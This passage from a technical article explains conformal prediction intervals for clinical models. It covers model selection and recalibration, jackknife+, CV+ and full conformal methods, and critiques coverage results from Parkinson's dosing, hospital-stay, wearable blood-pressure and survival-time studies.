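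A larger calibration set reduces the effect of chance. With 200 candidates, coverage rose from 80.0% with 50 calibration records to 87.9% with 600. The simulation is also a rather unfavourable case, because the candidates are about equally good and chance decides which one is selected. If one model were clearly better than the rest, it would be selected with almost any calibration set, and the selection would lower coverage only slightly. In a test on real protein data, with 400 candidates and 500 calibration records, coverage was 88.1%.

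There is a mathematical limit on the damage. *Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021), by Yang and Kuchibhotla, is the source of the uncorrected rule, and they proved that for independent, identically distributed records the loss of coverage is at most about

(√(½ log 2M) + ⅓)/√n

where M is the number of candidates, n is the number of calibration records and the logarithm is natural. Because of the logarithm, adding candidates costs little once there are already many. But the bound is very cautious. With 100 calibration records it guarantees only 78% for two candidates and 67% for 1,600, well below the coverage in the simulation. Bringing the guaranteed loss down to one percentage point with 1,600 candidates would take about 55,000 calibration records. Raising the target to compensate is no solution for a small study: with 100 records, Liang, Zhu and Barber found that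 the adjusted intervals were infinite even with two candidates.

### Repairing the selection

The simplest fix is for the team to split its held-out patients again, using some to choose the model and the rest to calibrate it. In the simulation, coverage was then correct to within simulation error. With 100 held-out records, the intervals were only 2% to 5% wider than those of the best single model. With 50 held-out records and 200 candidate models, they were 14% wider.

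Liang, Zhu and Barber avoid the second split by including the new patient in the choice of model. The new patient's outcome is unknown, so their method tries every possible value. For each value, it adds the new patient to the calibration set with that value as the outcome, picks the best model for the enlarged set, and keeps the value if the new patient's error is not unusually large. All n + 1 patients have the same role in the choice, so the rank argument applies again.

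There is a shortcut when the errors are absolute residuals. Suppose a hospital has 19 calibration patients and a 90% target. Model A is selected because its 18th smallest error, 4.5 days, is the lowest. Model B's 18th smallest error is 4.8 days, but its 17th smallest is 4.2 days. Since 4.2 is less than 4.5, B might have been selected if the new patient had been included, so the method also uses B's prediction. If A predicts a stay of 5 days and B predicts 6, the method combines 5 ± 4.5 with 6 ± 4.5 and reports 0.5 to 10.5 days. The method ignores any model whose 17th smallest error is above 4.5 days, because that model could not have been selected.

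The drawback is small when the competing models make similar predictions. In the simulation described above, coverage was between 89.6% and 90.5% with 100 calibration records, and the intervals were 1% to 3% wider than those of the best single model. On the protein data, coverage was 89.9%.

Later work lets the choice of model vary from patient to patient. *Localized conformal model selection* (2026) proves finite-sample coverage for one such method, assuming independent, identically distributed records. The recalibration method in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) also allows this, but only if the selection rule, which may use the new patient's predictors, doesn't use the calibration data. A majority vote avoids choosing a model by keeping every value that more than half of the candidates' intervals contain. As *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (2025) notes,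 its guaranteed coverage is only 1 − 2α, or 80% when each interval has a 90% target.

### Stopping the training of a neural network

Early stopping is a form of model selection, though many analysts would not think of it as one. A neural network trains in repeated passes over the data, called epochs, and after too many it begins to overfit. The analyst therefore checks its error on held-out patients after each epoch and keeps the version with the smallest error. Training for 1,000 epochs gives up to 1,000 candidate models. If the analyst then uses the same held-out patients to set q, the errors used to set q have already influenced the choice of model.

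Liang, Zhou and Sesia (2023), in *Conformal inference is (almost) free for neural networks trained with early stopping*, point out that this double use breaks exchangeability. The standard solution is to divide the patients into three groups, for training, stopping and calibration. The paper's method needs only two, because it includes the new patient in the decision about when to stop. The analyst saves perhaps 100 versions of the network during training. For each possible value of the new patient's outcome, the method finds the version with the smallest total squared error on the held-out patients and the new patient together, then checks that value against that version's errors. Each version's total is a quadratic function of the unknown outcome, so a computer can quickly find the best version for each range of values. The resulting intervals have the full 1 − α guarantee.

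Their experiments are also somewhat reassuring for people who have already reused their data. On three regression datasets (protein structure, bicycle rentals and concrete strength), with 200 to 2,000 records in total for training, stopping and calibration, reuse without correction gave coverage and widths similar to those of the corrected method. It also did about as well on image classification and quantile regression. The researchers still recommend the corrected method, because reuse can fail, but they consider reuse defensible when the corrected method is impractical.

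This seems to conflict with the fall to 81.5% among 1,600 regressions. A likely explanation is that successive versions of one network make nearly the same errors, so 1,000 epochs provide far fewer distinct models to choose from than 1,000 regressions on different random predictors. Early stopping also selects on average squared error, whereas the regressions were selected directly on interval width, which luck distorts.

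Ordinary testing may also miss a small loss of coverage. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) examines procedures that use one calibration set for several successive stages of selection, and warns that reuse without correction may cause no detectable failure on benign data. In one of its simulations, reuse gave 24.4% coverage against a target of 25%, a shortfall that was clear only because the simulation used 100,000 calibration draws. A hospital with a few hundred test patients could not detect a difference that small. Good coverage on a test set therefore suggests that any loss is small, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

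### Refitting after calibration

Some teams calibrate correctly, then refit the model to all their patients to avoid wasting the calibration set, but keep the old q. That q was computed from the old model's errors, and nobody has measured the new model's errors on patients outside its training data.

Refitting the model to all the patients after calibration will often just make the intervals slightly too wide. Suppose a team has 100 patients and 10 predictors. It fits a least-squares regression to 50 patients, calibrates it on the other 50, and then refits it to all 100. By the formula for new patients' errors, the standard deviation falls from 1.12σ to 1.05σ, so keeping the old q gives coverage of about 92% for a 90% target.

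But more data can make a model worse. With 90 predictors and a signal as strong as in Barber and colleagues' simulation, the standard deviation of the error is about 2.6σ after fitting to 50 patients and 3.3σ after fitting to 100. Least squares is most erratic when there are about as many patients as predictors, as there are after the refit. (With 50 patients, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the simulation uses the one with the smallest coefficients.) Keeping the old q would give coverage of roughly 80%. The memorising algorithm is the extreme case, because its errors on new patients are about 50 after training on 50 patients and about 100 after training on 100, so the old q would never be large enough.

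*Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026), which is about networks that can answer before running all their layers, also warns that coverage may fail if a model changes after calibration. Its procedure freezes the whole model, the score and the stopping schedule before the final calibration. A vendor's update to a dosing model has the same effect as a refit, so a hospital that installs one needs to recalibrate on patients whose data the vendor did not use.

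## Can the same patients be used for fitting and for calibration?

When a clinic has only 100 patients, splitting them leaves few for fitting, for calibration, or for both. For a least-squares regression with 30 predictors, the formula for errors on new patients gives a standard deviation of 1.61σ if the model is fitted to 50 patients and 1.20σ if it is fitted to all 100, so fitting to 50 makes the intervals about a third wider. Fitting to 90 reduces the standard deviation to 1.23σ but leaves only ten patients for calibration. For a 90% interval, q is then the largest of ten errors, so one unusual patient sets the width for everyone. The interval also depends on the random split, so two analysts with the same records can give the same patient different intervals.

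Several methods use every patient for both fitting and calibration. Most of them fit the model repeatedly, leaving out different patients each time, and measure each patient's error with a model fitted only to other patients. These methods need more computing than a single split and usually have weaker guarantees.

### Leaving out one patient at a time

The oldest of these methods is the jackknife, which belongs to a family of leave-one-out techniques from the 1940s and 1950s. For each of the n patients, the analyst fits the model to the other n − 1 and records the absolute error on the patient left out:

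Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)|

where f₋ᵢ is the model fitted without patient i. The analyst then fits a model f to all n patients and reports f(x) ± q for a new patient with predictors x. As before, q is the k-th smallest of the errors, with k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.

Overfitting doesn't shrink these errors, because no patient helps to fit the model that predicts their own outcome. But the jackknife has no general coverage guarantee. Kim, Xu and Barber (2020) point out in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* that the errors come from models fitted to n − 1 patients, while the interval surrounds the prediction of a model fitted to n. One extra patient usually makes little difference, but it changes some algorithms' predictions a great deal.

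The memorising algorithm from the previous section shows how bad this can get. Every outcome is zero, but the algorithm predicts n, the number of patients it was trained on, for any patient it has not seen. With 100 patients, each leave-one-out model predicts 99 for the patient left out, so every error is 99. The full model predicts 100 for a new patient, so the interval runs from 1 to 199 and never contains the true outcome of zero.

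### The jackknife+

Barber and colleagues fixed the method by replacing the full model's prediction for the new patient with the n leave-one-out predictions. To make the two formulas comparable, let j = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, which is α(n + 1) rounded down.

- jackknife: from the j-th smallest of f(x) − Rᵢ to the k-th smallest of f(x) + Rᵢ
- jackknife+: from the j-th smallest of f₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ to the k-th smallest of f₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ

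Four past patients are enough for an illustration with an 80% target, for which j is 1 and k is 4. Here are some invented lengths of stay, in days, for a new patient whose predicted stay is 6 days when the model is fitted to all four:

| Patient left out | Error on that patient | Prediction for the new patient | Prediction minus error | Prediction plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
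| B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 7 | 11 |

The jackknife uses the largest error, 3 days, and gives an interval of 3 to 9 days. The jackknife+ uses the smallest number in the fourth column and the largest in the fifth, which gives 3 to 11 days. Its upper limit is higher because the prediction for the new patient rises from 6 days to 9 when patient D is left out, and the jackknife does not account for this change.

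If leaving out a patient hardly changes the predictions, the two intervals are almost the same. With the memorising algorithm, each leave-one-out model predicts 99 for the new patient, so the jackknife+ interval is 99 ± 99, or 0 to 198, which barely contains the true outcome.

### Where the factor of two comes from

The jackknife+ has coverage of at least 1 − 2α for any distribution and any model, provided the patients are exchangeable and the fitting algorithm ignores the order of the records. The guaranteed coverage is therefore only 80% for a 90% target and 60% for an 80% target.

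In their proof, Barber and colleagues compare patients in pairs, as in a tournament. With 19 past patients and a new one, they compare each of the 20 patients with every other. For each pair, they fit the model to the other 18 patients, and the patient with the larger prediction error wins. A patient who wins many comparisons is therefore hard to predict.

The model fitted without past patient i and the new patient is f₋ᵢ, which the jackknife+ already uses. With a 90% target, if the new patient's outcome falls outside the interval, they won at least 18 of their 19 games. The remaining step is to count how many of the 20 players could win that many.

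If there are s such players, they play s(s − 1)/2 games among themselves, and each game has a loser. Each of them can lose at most one game, so s(s − 1)/2 ≤ s, and s is at most 3. Since the patients are exchangeable, the new patient is no more likely than any other to be one of these players, so the chance of a miss is at most 3/20, or 15%. For general n and α, the same count gives s ≤ 2α(n + 1) − 1, so the chance of a miss is below 2α.

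In split conformal prediction, all the errors come from one model, so they form a single ranking. Only the top two players can win at least 18 games, which gives a 10% chance of a miss. In the tournament, each game uses a different model, so the results can be circular: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If all three also beat everyone else, each wins 18 games.

No better general guarantee is possible. Barber and colleagues construct an example in which a share of nearly 2α of patients is hard to predict. Each hard patient has a larger error than every easy patient and about half of the other hard ones, or about 1 − α of all patients, so nearly all the hard patients fall outside their intervals. However, they prove only that coverage in this example is at most 1 − 2α + 6√(log n / n). With a 90% target, this bound is 82% for a million patients but 98% for ten thousand, so the result doesn't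 show that a small clinic could see coverage near 80%.

A team that needs a guarantee of 90% can run the jackknife+ with a 95% target. The intervals are then wider.

The team also has to repeat the whole fitting procedure each time it leaves out a patient. If it chooses its predictors or the strength of a ridge penalty using every patient's outcome, and then refits only the coefficients, the patient left out has already influenced the model. The errors may then be too small, for the same reason that training residuals are.

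### Why coverage is usually better than the guarantee

Using the same patients for fitting and calibration gives circular results only if the model is unstable. A model has out-of-sample stability, as defined in the previous section, if removing one patient changes a new patient's prediction by more than ε with probability at most ν. Under this condition, both the jackknife and the jackknife+ have close to their target coverage. For independent, identically distributed patients, extending the jackknife interval by ε at each end gives coverage of at least 1 − α − 2√ν. For the jackknife+, Barber and colleagues prove a bound of 1 − α − 4√ν with an extension of 2ε, but they attribute the difference to how they define stability.

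Unlike the naive interval, the jackknife doesn't also require in-sample stability. This helps a great deal in nearest-neighbour prediction, where ε can be zero and ν is K/n. With five neighbours and a 90% target, the jackknife's guaranteed coverage is 85.5% for ten thousand patients and 89.6% for a million. The naive interval's coverage stayed at about 82% regardless of the registry's size.

### A guarantee at the full target

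The jackknife-minmax method restores the guarantee of 1 − α by using the most extreme leave-one-out predictions:

- lower limit: the smallest f₋ᵢ(x), minus q
- upper limit: the largest f₋ᵢ(x), plus q

In the four-patient example, the predictions range from 5 to 9 days and q is 3 days, so the interval is 2 to 12 days. An interval built this way always contains the jackknife+ interval.

The guarantee again follows from the tournament. Under the minmax rules, a patient wins a game only if their smallest error across all their games is larger than the opponent's error in that game. Among the patients with enough wins to count as misses, the one with the lowest smallest error cannot beat any of the others. This rules out circular results and limits the misses to a share α. But the intervals are generally too wide in practice, and Barber and colleagues prefer the jackknife+.

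### Leaving out groups of patients

Fitting a slow model once per patient may take too long. CV+ divides the patients into K equal groups, called folds, and fits only K models, each without one fold. Each patient's error comes from the model fitted without their fold, and is paired with that model's prediction for the new patient. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the jackknife+, which is CV+ with one patient in each fold. The CV+ intervals are likely to be slightly wider, because each model is fitted to fewer patients.

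The guarantee is about 1 − 2α, but "about" matters in a small study. Barber and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − 2α minus the smaller of these two quantities:

- 2(1 − 1/K)/(n/K + 1)
- (1 − K/n)/(K + 1)

With ten folds and 200 patients, the smaller loss is 8.6 percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees 71.4% coverage. With ten folds and 10,000 patients, the loss is only 0.2 points.

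CV+ grew out of cross-conformal prediction, which Vovk described in *Cross-conformal predictors* (2012). Vovk had no proof of validity at the time and relied on tests with a standard set of spam emails. Cross-conformal prediction sets always lie inside the CV+ interval but can have gaps in them. They are hard to analyse because the folds share training data, which makes their results dependent on one another. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) proves that coverage approaches the target in large samples under mild assumptions. For classification, *Aggregation in conformal e-classification* (2026) describes a variant based on e-values, which are measures of evidence that remain valid when averaged. Its guarantee avoids the gap between the coverage that can be proved and the coverage that usually occurs.

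### Trying every possible outcome

Full conformal prediction, the original version of the method, uses every patient for both fitting and calibration. For each possible outcome y, the analyst adds the new patient to the data with that outcome and refits the model to all n + 1 patients. If the new patient's residual is no larger than the k-th smallest of the others, y goes into the prediction set. When y is the true outcome, all n + 1 patients were used in the fitting in the same way, so the rank argument applies and coverage is at least 1 − α.

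In the earlier example, the model predicted the average of two past stays, 3 and 7 days, and the naive interval had 33% coverage against a target of two in three. Full conformal prediction tests each possible stay for the new patient by including it in the average. If the new stay is 10 days, the average of all three is 6.7 days. The new patient is 3.3 days from that average and the patient who stayed 3 days is further away, so the interval includes 10 days. It excludes 12 days, because that stay would be the furthest from the average. The full interval is −1 to 11 days. Its coverage is exactly two in three if there are no ties, because only one of the three patients can be the furthest from the average of all three.

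The jackknife+ happens to give the same interval here. The plain jackknife gives 1 to 9 days, which would have about 55% coverage if lengths of stay were normally distributed.

Computing cost is the main obstacle to full conformal prediction. The analyst must refit the model for every new patient and every possible outcome, usually on a grid of values. The table compares the methods for a hospital with 200 past patients, 100 new ones and a grid of 200 outcomes:

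| Method | Guaranteed coverage, 90% target | Guaranteed coverage, 80% target | Model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive interval | none | none | 1 |
| Jackknife | none | none | 201 |
| Jackknife+ | 80% | 60% | 200 |
| CV+ with ten folds | 71.4% | 51.4% | 10 |
| Jackknife-minmax | 90% | 80% | 200 |
| Split conformal | 90% | 80% | 1 |
| Full conformal | 90% | 80% | 20,000 |

For least squares and ridge regression, a single fit gives all the leave-one-out errors, and full conformal sets are also quick to calculate. For other models, researchers use approximations. *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) approximates the leave-one-out fits, and *Approximate full conformal prediction in an RKHS* (2026) approximates full conformal sets for ridge-like models while keeping the 1 − α guarantee.

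Full conformal prediction can also give useless intervals, because it computes residuals on the same patients used to fit the model. If the model is flexible enough to fit all n + 1 outcomes exactly, every residual is zero whatever value the analyst tries for the new patient's outcome. No value is excluded, so the interval is infinite.

### Ensembles that leave patients out anyway

Many clinical models are ensembles, which average the predictions of many models. In bagging, each model is fitted to a bootstrap sample, meaning n patients drawn at random from the n available, with repeats allowed. A typical sample omits about 37% of the patients. To get a leave-one-out prediction for a patient, the jackknife+-after-bootstrap of Kim and colleagues averages only the models whose samples omitted that patient. This needs no extra fitting, whereas an ordinary jackknife+ around an ensemble of 100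 models would need 20,000 fits for 200 patients.

The guarantee is again 1 − 2α, but the number of models has to be random. If an analyst decides on 100 models in advance, all 100 omit the new patient, but only about 37 omit any given past patient. This asymmetry breaks the tournament argument. Kim and colleagues restore the symmetry by drawing the number of models from a binomial distribution, as if the bootstrap samples came from all n + 1 patients and the analyst discarded those containing the new one. For an ensemble of about 100 models and a study of 100 patients, the number of models is the number of successes in 270 trials, each with a 37% chance of success.

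With a fixed number of models, the guarantee also requires that the average prediction depend little on which bootstrap samples were drawn. Averages of many bounded predictions meet this condition, so Kim and colleagues expect fixing the number to make little difference in large ensembles. They trained small ensembles on 40 cases at a time from three real datasets and found coverage near the 90% target. In *CASCADE Conformal Prediction*, Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the method on Parkinson's doses and found much worse coverage, 60.6% against an 80% target.

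### What happens in simulations and on real data

Barber and colleagues compared the methods in the least-squares simulation from the previous section, where the naive interval's coverage fell to zero once there were 100 predictors for 100 records. The target coverage was 90%, and the results are averages over 50 repetitions.

The jackknife and the jackknife+ both had about 90% coverage, with nearly identical widths, as long as there were clearly fewer predictors than records. At 100 predictors, the jackknife's coverage dropped to around 50%, because least squares is then so unstable that removing one record can change the predictions completely. The jackknife+ kept its coverage at 90% with only slightly wider intervals. With many more predictors than records, least squares becomes stable again, so the jackknife's coverage recovered.

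Split conformal prediction was the only other method to stay at 90% coverage throughout. Its intervals were widest near 50 predictors, because it trained on only 50 records, while the other methods' intervals were widest near 100. The number of predictors therefore affects which of the two methods looks better, and Barber and colleagues warn against reading much into that spike in width. The jackknife-minmax intervals had more than 90% coverage at every setting.

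The tests on real data are closer to clinical use. One of the three datasets was the 2016 Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which covered 33,005 Americans and had 107 predictors such as age, income and occupation. The outcome was the logarithm of a score of each person's health care use, including doctor's visits, hospital visits and days in nursing homes. The other datasets were about crime rates and comments on blog posts. The researchers trained on 200 random cases, tested on the rest, and repeated this 20 times for ridge regression, random forests and neural networks.

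The jackknife and the jackknife+ both had coverage extremely close to 90%. With the less stable models, the jackknife+ sometimes had slightly higher coverage and slightly wider intervals. The naive interval under-covered in some settings, and jackknife-minmax generally over-covered. Split conformal prediction had about the right coverage, but its intervals were sometimes as narrow as those of the jackknife+ and sometimes much wider. The width of ten-fold CV+ intervals was usually between those of split conformal and the jackknife+.

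These results support Barber and colleagues' recommendation to use the jackknife+ when data are scarce and refitting is practical. But random sampling made the training and test cases exchangeable by design, and only one dataset concerned health. The jackknife+'s advantage over splitting should also shrink as the dataset grows, since half of a large registry may be enough to fit the model.

A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't refit it, so it can't use the jackknife+ or CV+. It doesn't need these methods, because it can use all its own patients for calibration, as long as the vendor didn't use any of them for fitting.

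## How far does coverage fall in clinical regression?

The CASCADE study of Parkinson's disease compared the naive interval with conformal methods on the same hospital records. With an 80% target, the naive interval contained the true outcome in 52.5% of cases, and the split conformal interval contained it in 84.0%.

People with Parkinson's often take several drugs, so doctors convert each one into an equivalent dose of levodopa, the standard treatment, and add up the results. Diaz-Rincon and colleagues used the records of 631 patients at University of Florida Health to predict how this total would change from one hospital visit to the next. One model predicts whether the dose will change at all, and a second predicts by how much. Both use XGBoost, a program that adds up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones.

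The results for the second model, with 95% confidence intervals for the coverage, were:

| Method | Coverage (80% target) | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive interval | 52.5% (46.9–58.3%) | 0.031 |
| Jackknife+-after-bootstrap | 60.6% (54.7–65.8%) | 0.132 |
| CV+ with ten folds | 83.5% (79.2–87.6%) | 0.100 |
| Split conformal | 84.0% (80.1–87.9%) | 0.113 |

By the researchers' usual conversion, a width of 0.113 means about ±5.7% of the current dose, and 0.031 means about ±1.6%.

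The CASCADE study probably computed its naive interval from training residuals, and its appendix probably misdescribes the method. The appendix defines the interval with errors on the calibration set, which would make it split conformal prediction without the "+1". But dropping the "+1" moves q by at most one place in the ordered list of errors, which is unlikely to explain why the split conformal intervals were 3.6 times as wide. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction of Parkinson's Disease Medication Needs* (Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same patients, defined the naive interval with errors on the training set.

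If so, 80% of the training residuals were at most 0.0155, half the width of the naive interval, but only 52.5% of the errors on new cases were that small. Boosting makes such a gap likely because each new tree is built to shrink the training residuals.

The poor result for the jackknife+-after-bootstrap needs a different explanation. Its 60.6% coverage meets its guarantee, which is only 60% for an 80% target, but its intervals were wider than the split conformal ones and still missed far more outcomes. The formula in the 2025 paper may explain why. It takes quantiles of the leave-one-out predictions for the new patient and leaves out the errors on past patients, so the interval measures how much the ensemble's predictions vary, which can be much less than their distance from the truth. If the CASCADE study used the same formula, we can learn little from its result about the method that Kim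 and colleagues proposed.

### Whom the Parkinson's test counted

The main comparison excluded the observations in which the dose didn't change, about three quarters of the total. The researchers also tested split conformal prediction on the patients whom the first model expected to need a change. Coverage was 79.4%, close to the target, but the mean width was 0.662, almost six times the width in the main comparison. This group presumably includes patients whose dose stayed the same, and a model of dose changes makes large errors on them. The wider figure is more realistic for a clinic, because a neurologist doesn't know in advance which patients' doses will change.

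The paper's percentages are consistent with a test set of 307 cases with a changed dose. A quarter of the 631 patients is only about 158, so many patients must have contributed more than one pair of visits. The paper describes the split as random but doesn't say whether it kept each patient's visits together. If the split separated them, the results apply to further visits by patients already in the training data, and naive coverage for new patients could be even lower.

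The model also explained 98% of the variance in dose changes, which is surprisingly high for a forecast of doctors' decisions. In the 2025 paper, the strongest predictor of whether a dose would change was the patient's average dose per visit. If that average includes the visit to be predicted, the model's input contains part of the answer. Split conformal coverage could still be correct, since the calibration cases would have the same advantage, but the intervals would be narrower than in real use. With simpler regressions in place of XGBoost, the second model explained 8% of the variance, split conformal coverage was 78.5%, and the width rose to 1.649.

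Diaz-Rincon and colleagues interpret the 84.0% coverage of split conformal prediction as a sign that fixed-width intervals are too cautious. Chance is a better explanation, because coverage in a single split can easily differ from the target by a few points. Elsewhere in the paper, they report intervals 0.128 wide and coverage of about 81% for what should be the same method.

The study's own method was meant to improve on split conformal prediction by varying the interval width with the first model's uncertainty. For the patients with the lowest uncertainty, its intervals were 38.9% narrower than the fixed-width split conformal intervals. However, they covered only 69.7% of these patients, compared with 81.1% for split conformal prediction. Over all patients, the new method reached 80.1% coverage, but its intervals were wider on average than the split conformal intervals, with a mean width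 of 0.148.

Raising the coverage target from 80% to 95% increases the split conformal width from 0.113 to 0.492, or roughly ±25% of the dose. Most of the model's errors were tiny and a few were large, so the last few points of coverage require much wider intervals.

### Forecasts further ahead

The 2025 paper forecast dose changes over four periods, again with an 80% target. These results are for a single model, without the first step that screens out patients whose dose will stay the same:

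| Forecast period | Naive: coverage and width | CV+: coverage and width |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 77.2%, 0.219 | 79.4%, 0.264 |
| 1 year | 73.3%, 0.322 | 81.1%, 0.460 |
| 2 years | 66.4%, 0.226 | 81.1%, 0.811 |
| 4 years | 53.6%, 0.142 | 84.0%, 0.501 |

Intervals should be wider for longer forecasts, and the CV+ intervals did widen up to two years. The naive interval was narrowest at four years, so a user who judged the forecasts by its width would trust the four-year forecast most, even though that interval missed almost half the outcomes. Fewer patients have records that long, so the same flexible model can probably fit their outcomes more closely.

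In the paper's main comparison, which averages over many settings, naive coverage was 64.8% and CV+ coverage was 82.6%. Adding the screening step raised naive coverage to 68.4% and left CV+ coverage nearly unchanged at 82.3%, with intervals about a fifth narrower. The paper's version of CV+ is more conservative than the one Barber and colleagues defined. It calculates an interval for each fold and reports the range from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit. This may be why its coverage is a little above the target.

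Diaz-Rincon and colleagues suggest that the naive interval might be useful for four-year forecasts, because in one setting it had 73.9% coverage with a width of only 0.063. The three coverage figures for that setting (73.9%, 78.3% and 100%) are consistent with a test group of 23, in which the naive interval would have contained the true value 17 times. That result is compatible with true coverage from about 52% to 90%.

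The researchers had also taken logarithms of the dose changes and replaced any value beyond the 5th or 95th percentile with the value at that percentile. The conversion from interval widths to percentages of a dose is therefore approximate. More importantly, the intervals never had to contain the largest changes, which may be the ones a neurologist most wants to predict.

### Length of hospital stay

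The gap looks even larger in the American length-of-stay data. With a 95% target, Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues found 14.1% coverage for Bayesian intervals and 95.0% for split conformal intervals. They did not test the naive interval. The Bayesian intervals averaged only 0.75 days wide, which was far too narrow for individual patients.

If the model's errors were normally distributed, a 95% interval for one patient would have to be about 25 days wide. Coverage was still only 22.1% with a 99% target.

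The formula for the Bayesian model includes a term for variation between patients in the same hospital and region, which alone should keep the intervals from being so narrow. The most likely explanation is that the calculation left this term out and returned a range for the average stay of similar patients, although the paper describes the intervals as including the term.

This is an inference from the widths, and it doesn't fit the paper's regional figures, which put Bayesian coverage at 38% to 41% in each of the four American regions. Overall coverage should be a weighted average of the regional figures, so it can't be 14.1% if all of them describe the same intervals.

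The split conformal intervals had the right coverage, but they were 16.3 days wide. A patient with a predicted stay of five days would get an interval from zero to about 13 days, from which a bed manager could learn little more than that the patient will probably leave within two weeks. The intervals were wide because the model was weak. Its root mean squared error was about 6.1 days, not much lower than the 7.1 days from predicting the average stay for everyone.

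Coverage also fell short among the patients whose stays were hardest to predict, which the overall figure does not show. When the researchers sorted admissions into fifths by the Bayesian model's uncertainty, split conformal coverage was 81.7% in the most uncertain fifth and between 96.2% and 99.7% in the others.

They tried to fix this with a hybrid method, which divides each calibration error by the Bayesian model's uncertainty about that patient and scales each new patient's interval by the model's uncertainty about them. Overall coverage was 94.3% and the mean width was 16.0 days. In the most uncertain fifth, coverage rose to 90.9%. This gain is hard to explain, because the hybrid intervals in that fifth were on average only one day wider than the split conformal ones, and adding half a day at each end would rarely cover another 9% of patients.

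The overall coverage of 94.3% is slightly below target, but the shortfall is larger than chance would usually produce with about 9,800 calibration patients in each split. Dividing by an uncertainty estimate doesn't affect the guarantee if the estimate is fixed before calibration, so some step in the weighting may have used the calibration patients.

### Blood pressure without a cuff

Wearable devices can estimate blood pressure from an electrocardiogram and an optical pulse signal. Shen, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty*, tested such estimates on 483 people who also wore an ordinary cuff for 24 hours. They used quantile regression, with one model predicting the value that 5% of readings should fall below and another predicting the value that 5% should exceed. The range between these values should contain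 90% of readings, but nothing guarantees that it will.

The conformal step corrects this range. For each calibration reading, the analyst calculates the distance outside the range, which is negative for readings inside it. The analyst extends the range at both ends by the k-th smallest of these distances. If the original range contained more than 90% of the calibration readings, the correction would be negative and the range would shrink.

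With a 90% target, the correction widened the ranges for systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by 1.4 mmHg at each end by day and 4.3 mmHg at night. For diastolic pressure, it widened them by 1.2 and 3.3 mmHg. The uncorrected ranges therefore contained fewer than 90% of the calibration readings. After the correction, coverage on other people was between 89.1% and 91.7%.

The paper doesn't report coverage for the uncalibrated ranges, but its other results allow a rough estimate. Raising the target from 90% to 95% widened the ranges by about 1.0 to 1.3 mmHg at each end per percentage point of coverage. At that rate, the uncalibrated ranges were about one percentage point below target by day and three or four points below at night. The true gap was probably somewhat larger, because each extra mmHg usually captures more readings when coverage is lower. Even so, it is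 far smaller than the gap in the Parkinson's data.

The calibrated intervals are still too wide for much clinical use. Errors in the systolic estimates had a standard deviation of 18 mmHg, compared with 20 mmHg for the readings. If the errors are roughly normal, a 90% interval has to be about 60 mmHg wide. An estimate of 130 would have a range of about 100 to 160, which extends well to both sides of 140, the usual threshold for hypertension. The calibration also ranked readings rather than people, so coverage could be much lower than 90% for some wearers.

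### Survival times

Intervals for survival times follow a different pattern. Many patients in a survival study have not had the event, such as death or a diagnosis, by the time the study ends or they drop out. Their event times are censored, meaning they are known only to be later than the last contact. A censored patient has no residual, so neither the naive interval nor ordinary split conformal prediction can use these data without an adjustment.

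Analysts usually fit a survival curve, which gives a patient's probability of remaining event-free past each point in time. An uncalibrated 90% interval runs from the time when this probability falls to 95% to the time when it reaches 5%. *Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times* (Carvisiglia, Ranciati and Signorelli, 2026) also calls this interval naive, but its width comes from the fitted curve, not from training residuals.

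They compared it with a calibrated version in simulations with a 90% target. The curves came from a Cox model, a standard regression for survival times, and the simulated data deliberately broke its assumptions. The calibration works in three steps:

1. Refit the model to a bootstrap sample of the patients.
2. Draw one patient with a known event time, and look up the survival probability that the refitted curve gives for that time. Late events have a higher chance of being drawn, because censoring hides more of them.
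3. Repeat this many times, and use the 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting probabilities in place of 5% and 95%.

The patient drawn in the second step is often in the bootstrap sample too, so the rank argument doesn't apply. The paper proves only that coverage approaches the target as the sample grows.

The table shows results for 1,000 simulated patients with three repeatedly measured predictors, under mild violations of the Cox model. The predictions were for patients still free of the event after four years. In the last two columns, the researchers cut off each interval at the latest event in the training data.

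| Patients censored | Uncalibrated | Calibrated | Uncalibrated, cut off | Calibrated, cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.7% | 89.1% | 89.5% | 88.8% |
| 35% | 91.0% | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 88.0% | 78.6% | 78.2% |

Across all the simulations, coverage was between 89% and 95% for the uncalibrated intervals and between 86% and 93% for the calibrated ones. The uncalibrated intervals were often too wide. When half the patients were censored, for example, their mean width after the cut-off was 7.0 years, compared with 6.4 years for the calibrated intervals.

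A Cox model with three predictors is unlikely to overfit data from 1,000 patients. Its intervals fail mainly because the survival curve has the wrong shape or lacks data at later times. Either problem can make an interval too wide or too narrow. With heavy censoring, the curve may never fall to 5%, so the interval has no upper limit and can't miss a late event. This explains much of the high coverage. After the cut-off, coverage was well below 90% for both methods.

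The results for upper limits alone are harder to interpret. In the worst setting, the event time fell within a 90% upper limit for 26% of patients without calibration and 40% with it. Yet the uncalibrated two-sided interval in the same setting contained the event time for 93% of patients, and its upper limit differs only in using a survival probability of 5% instead of 10%. Perhaps the one-sided calculation counted infinite limits as misses. But with 20 predictors, the uncalibrated upper limits were correct for up to 99.7% of patients, which suggests that infinite limits were counted as correct.

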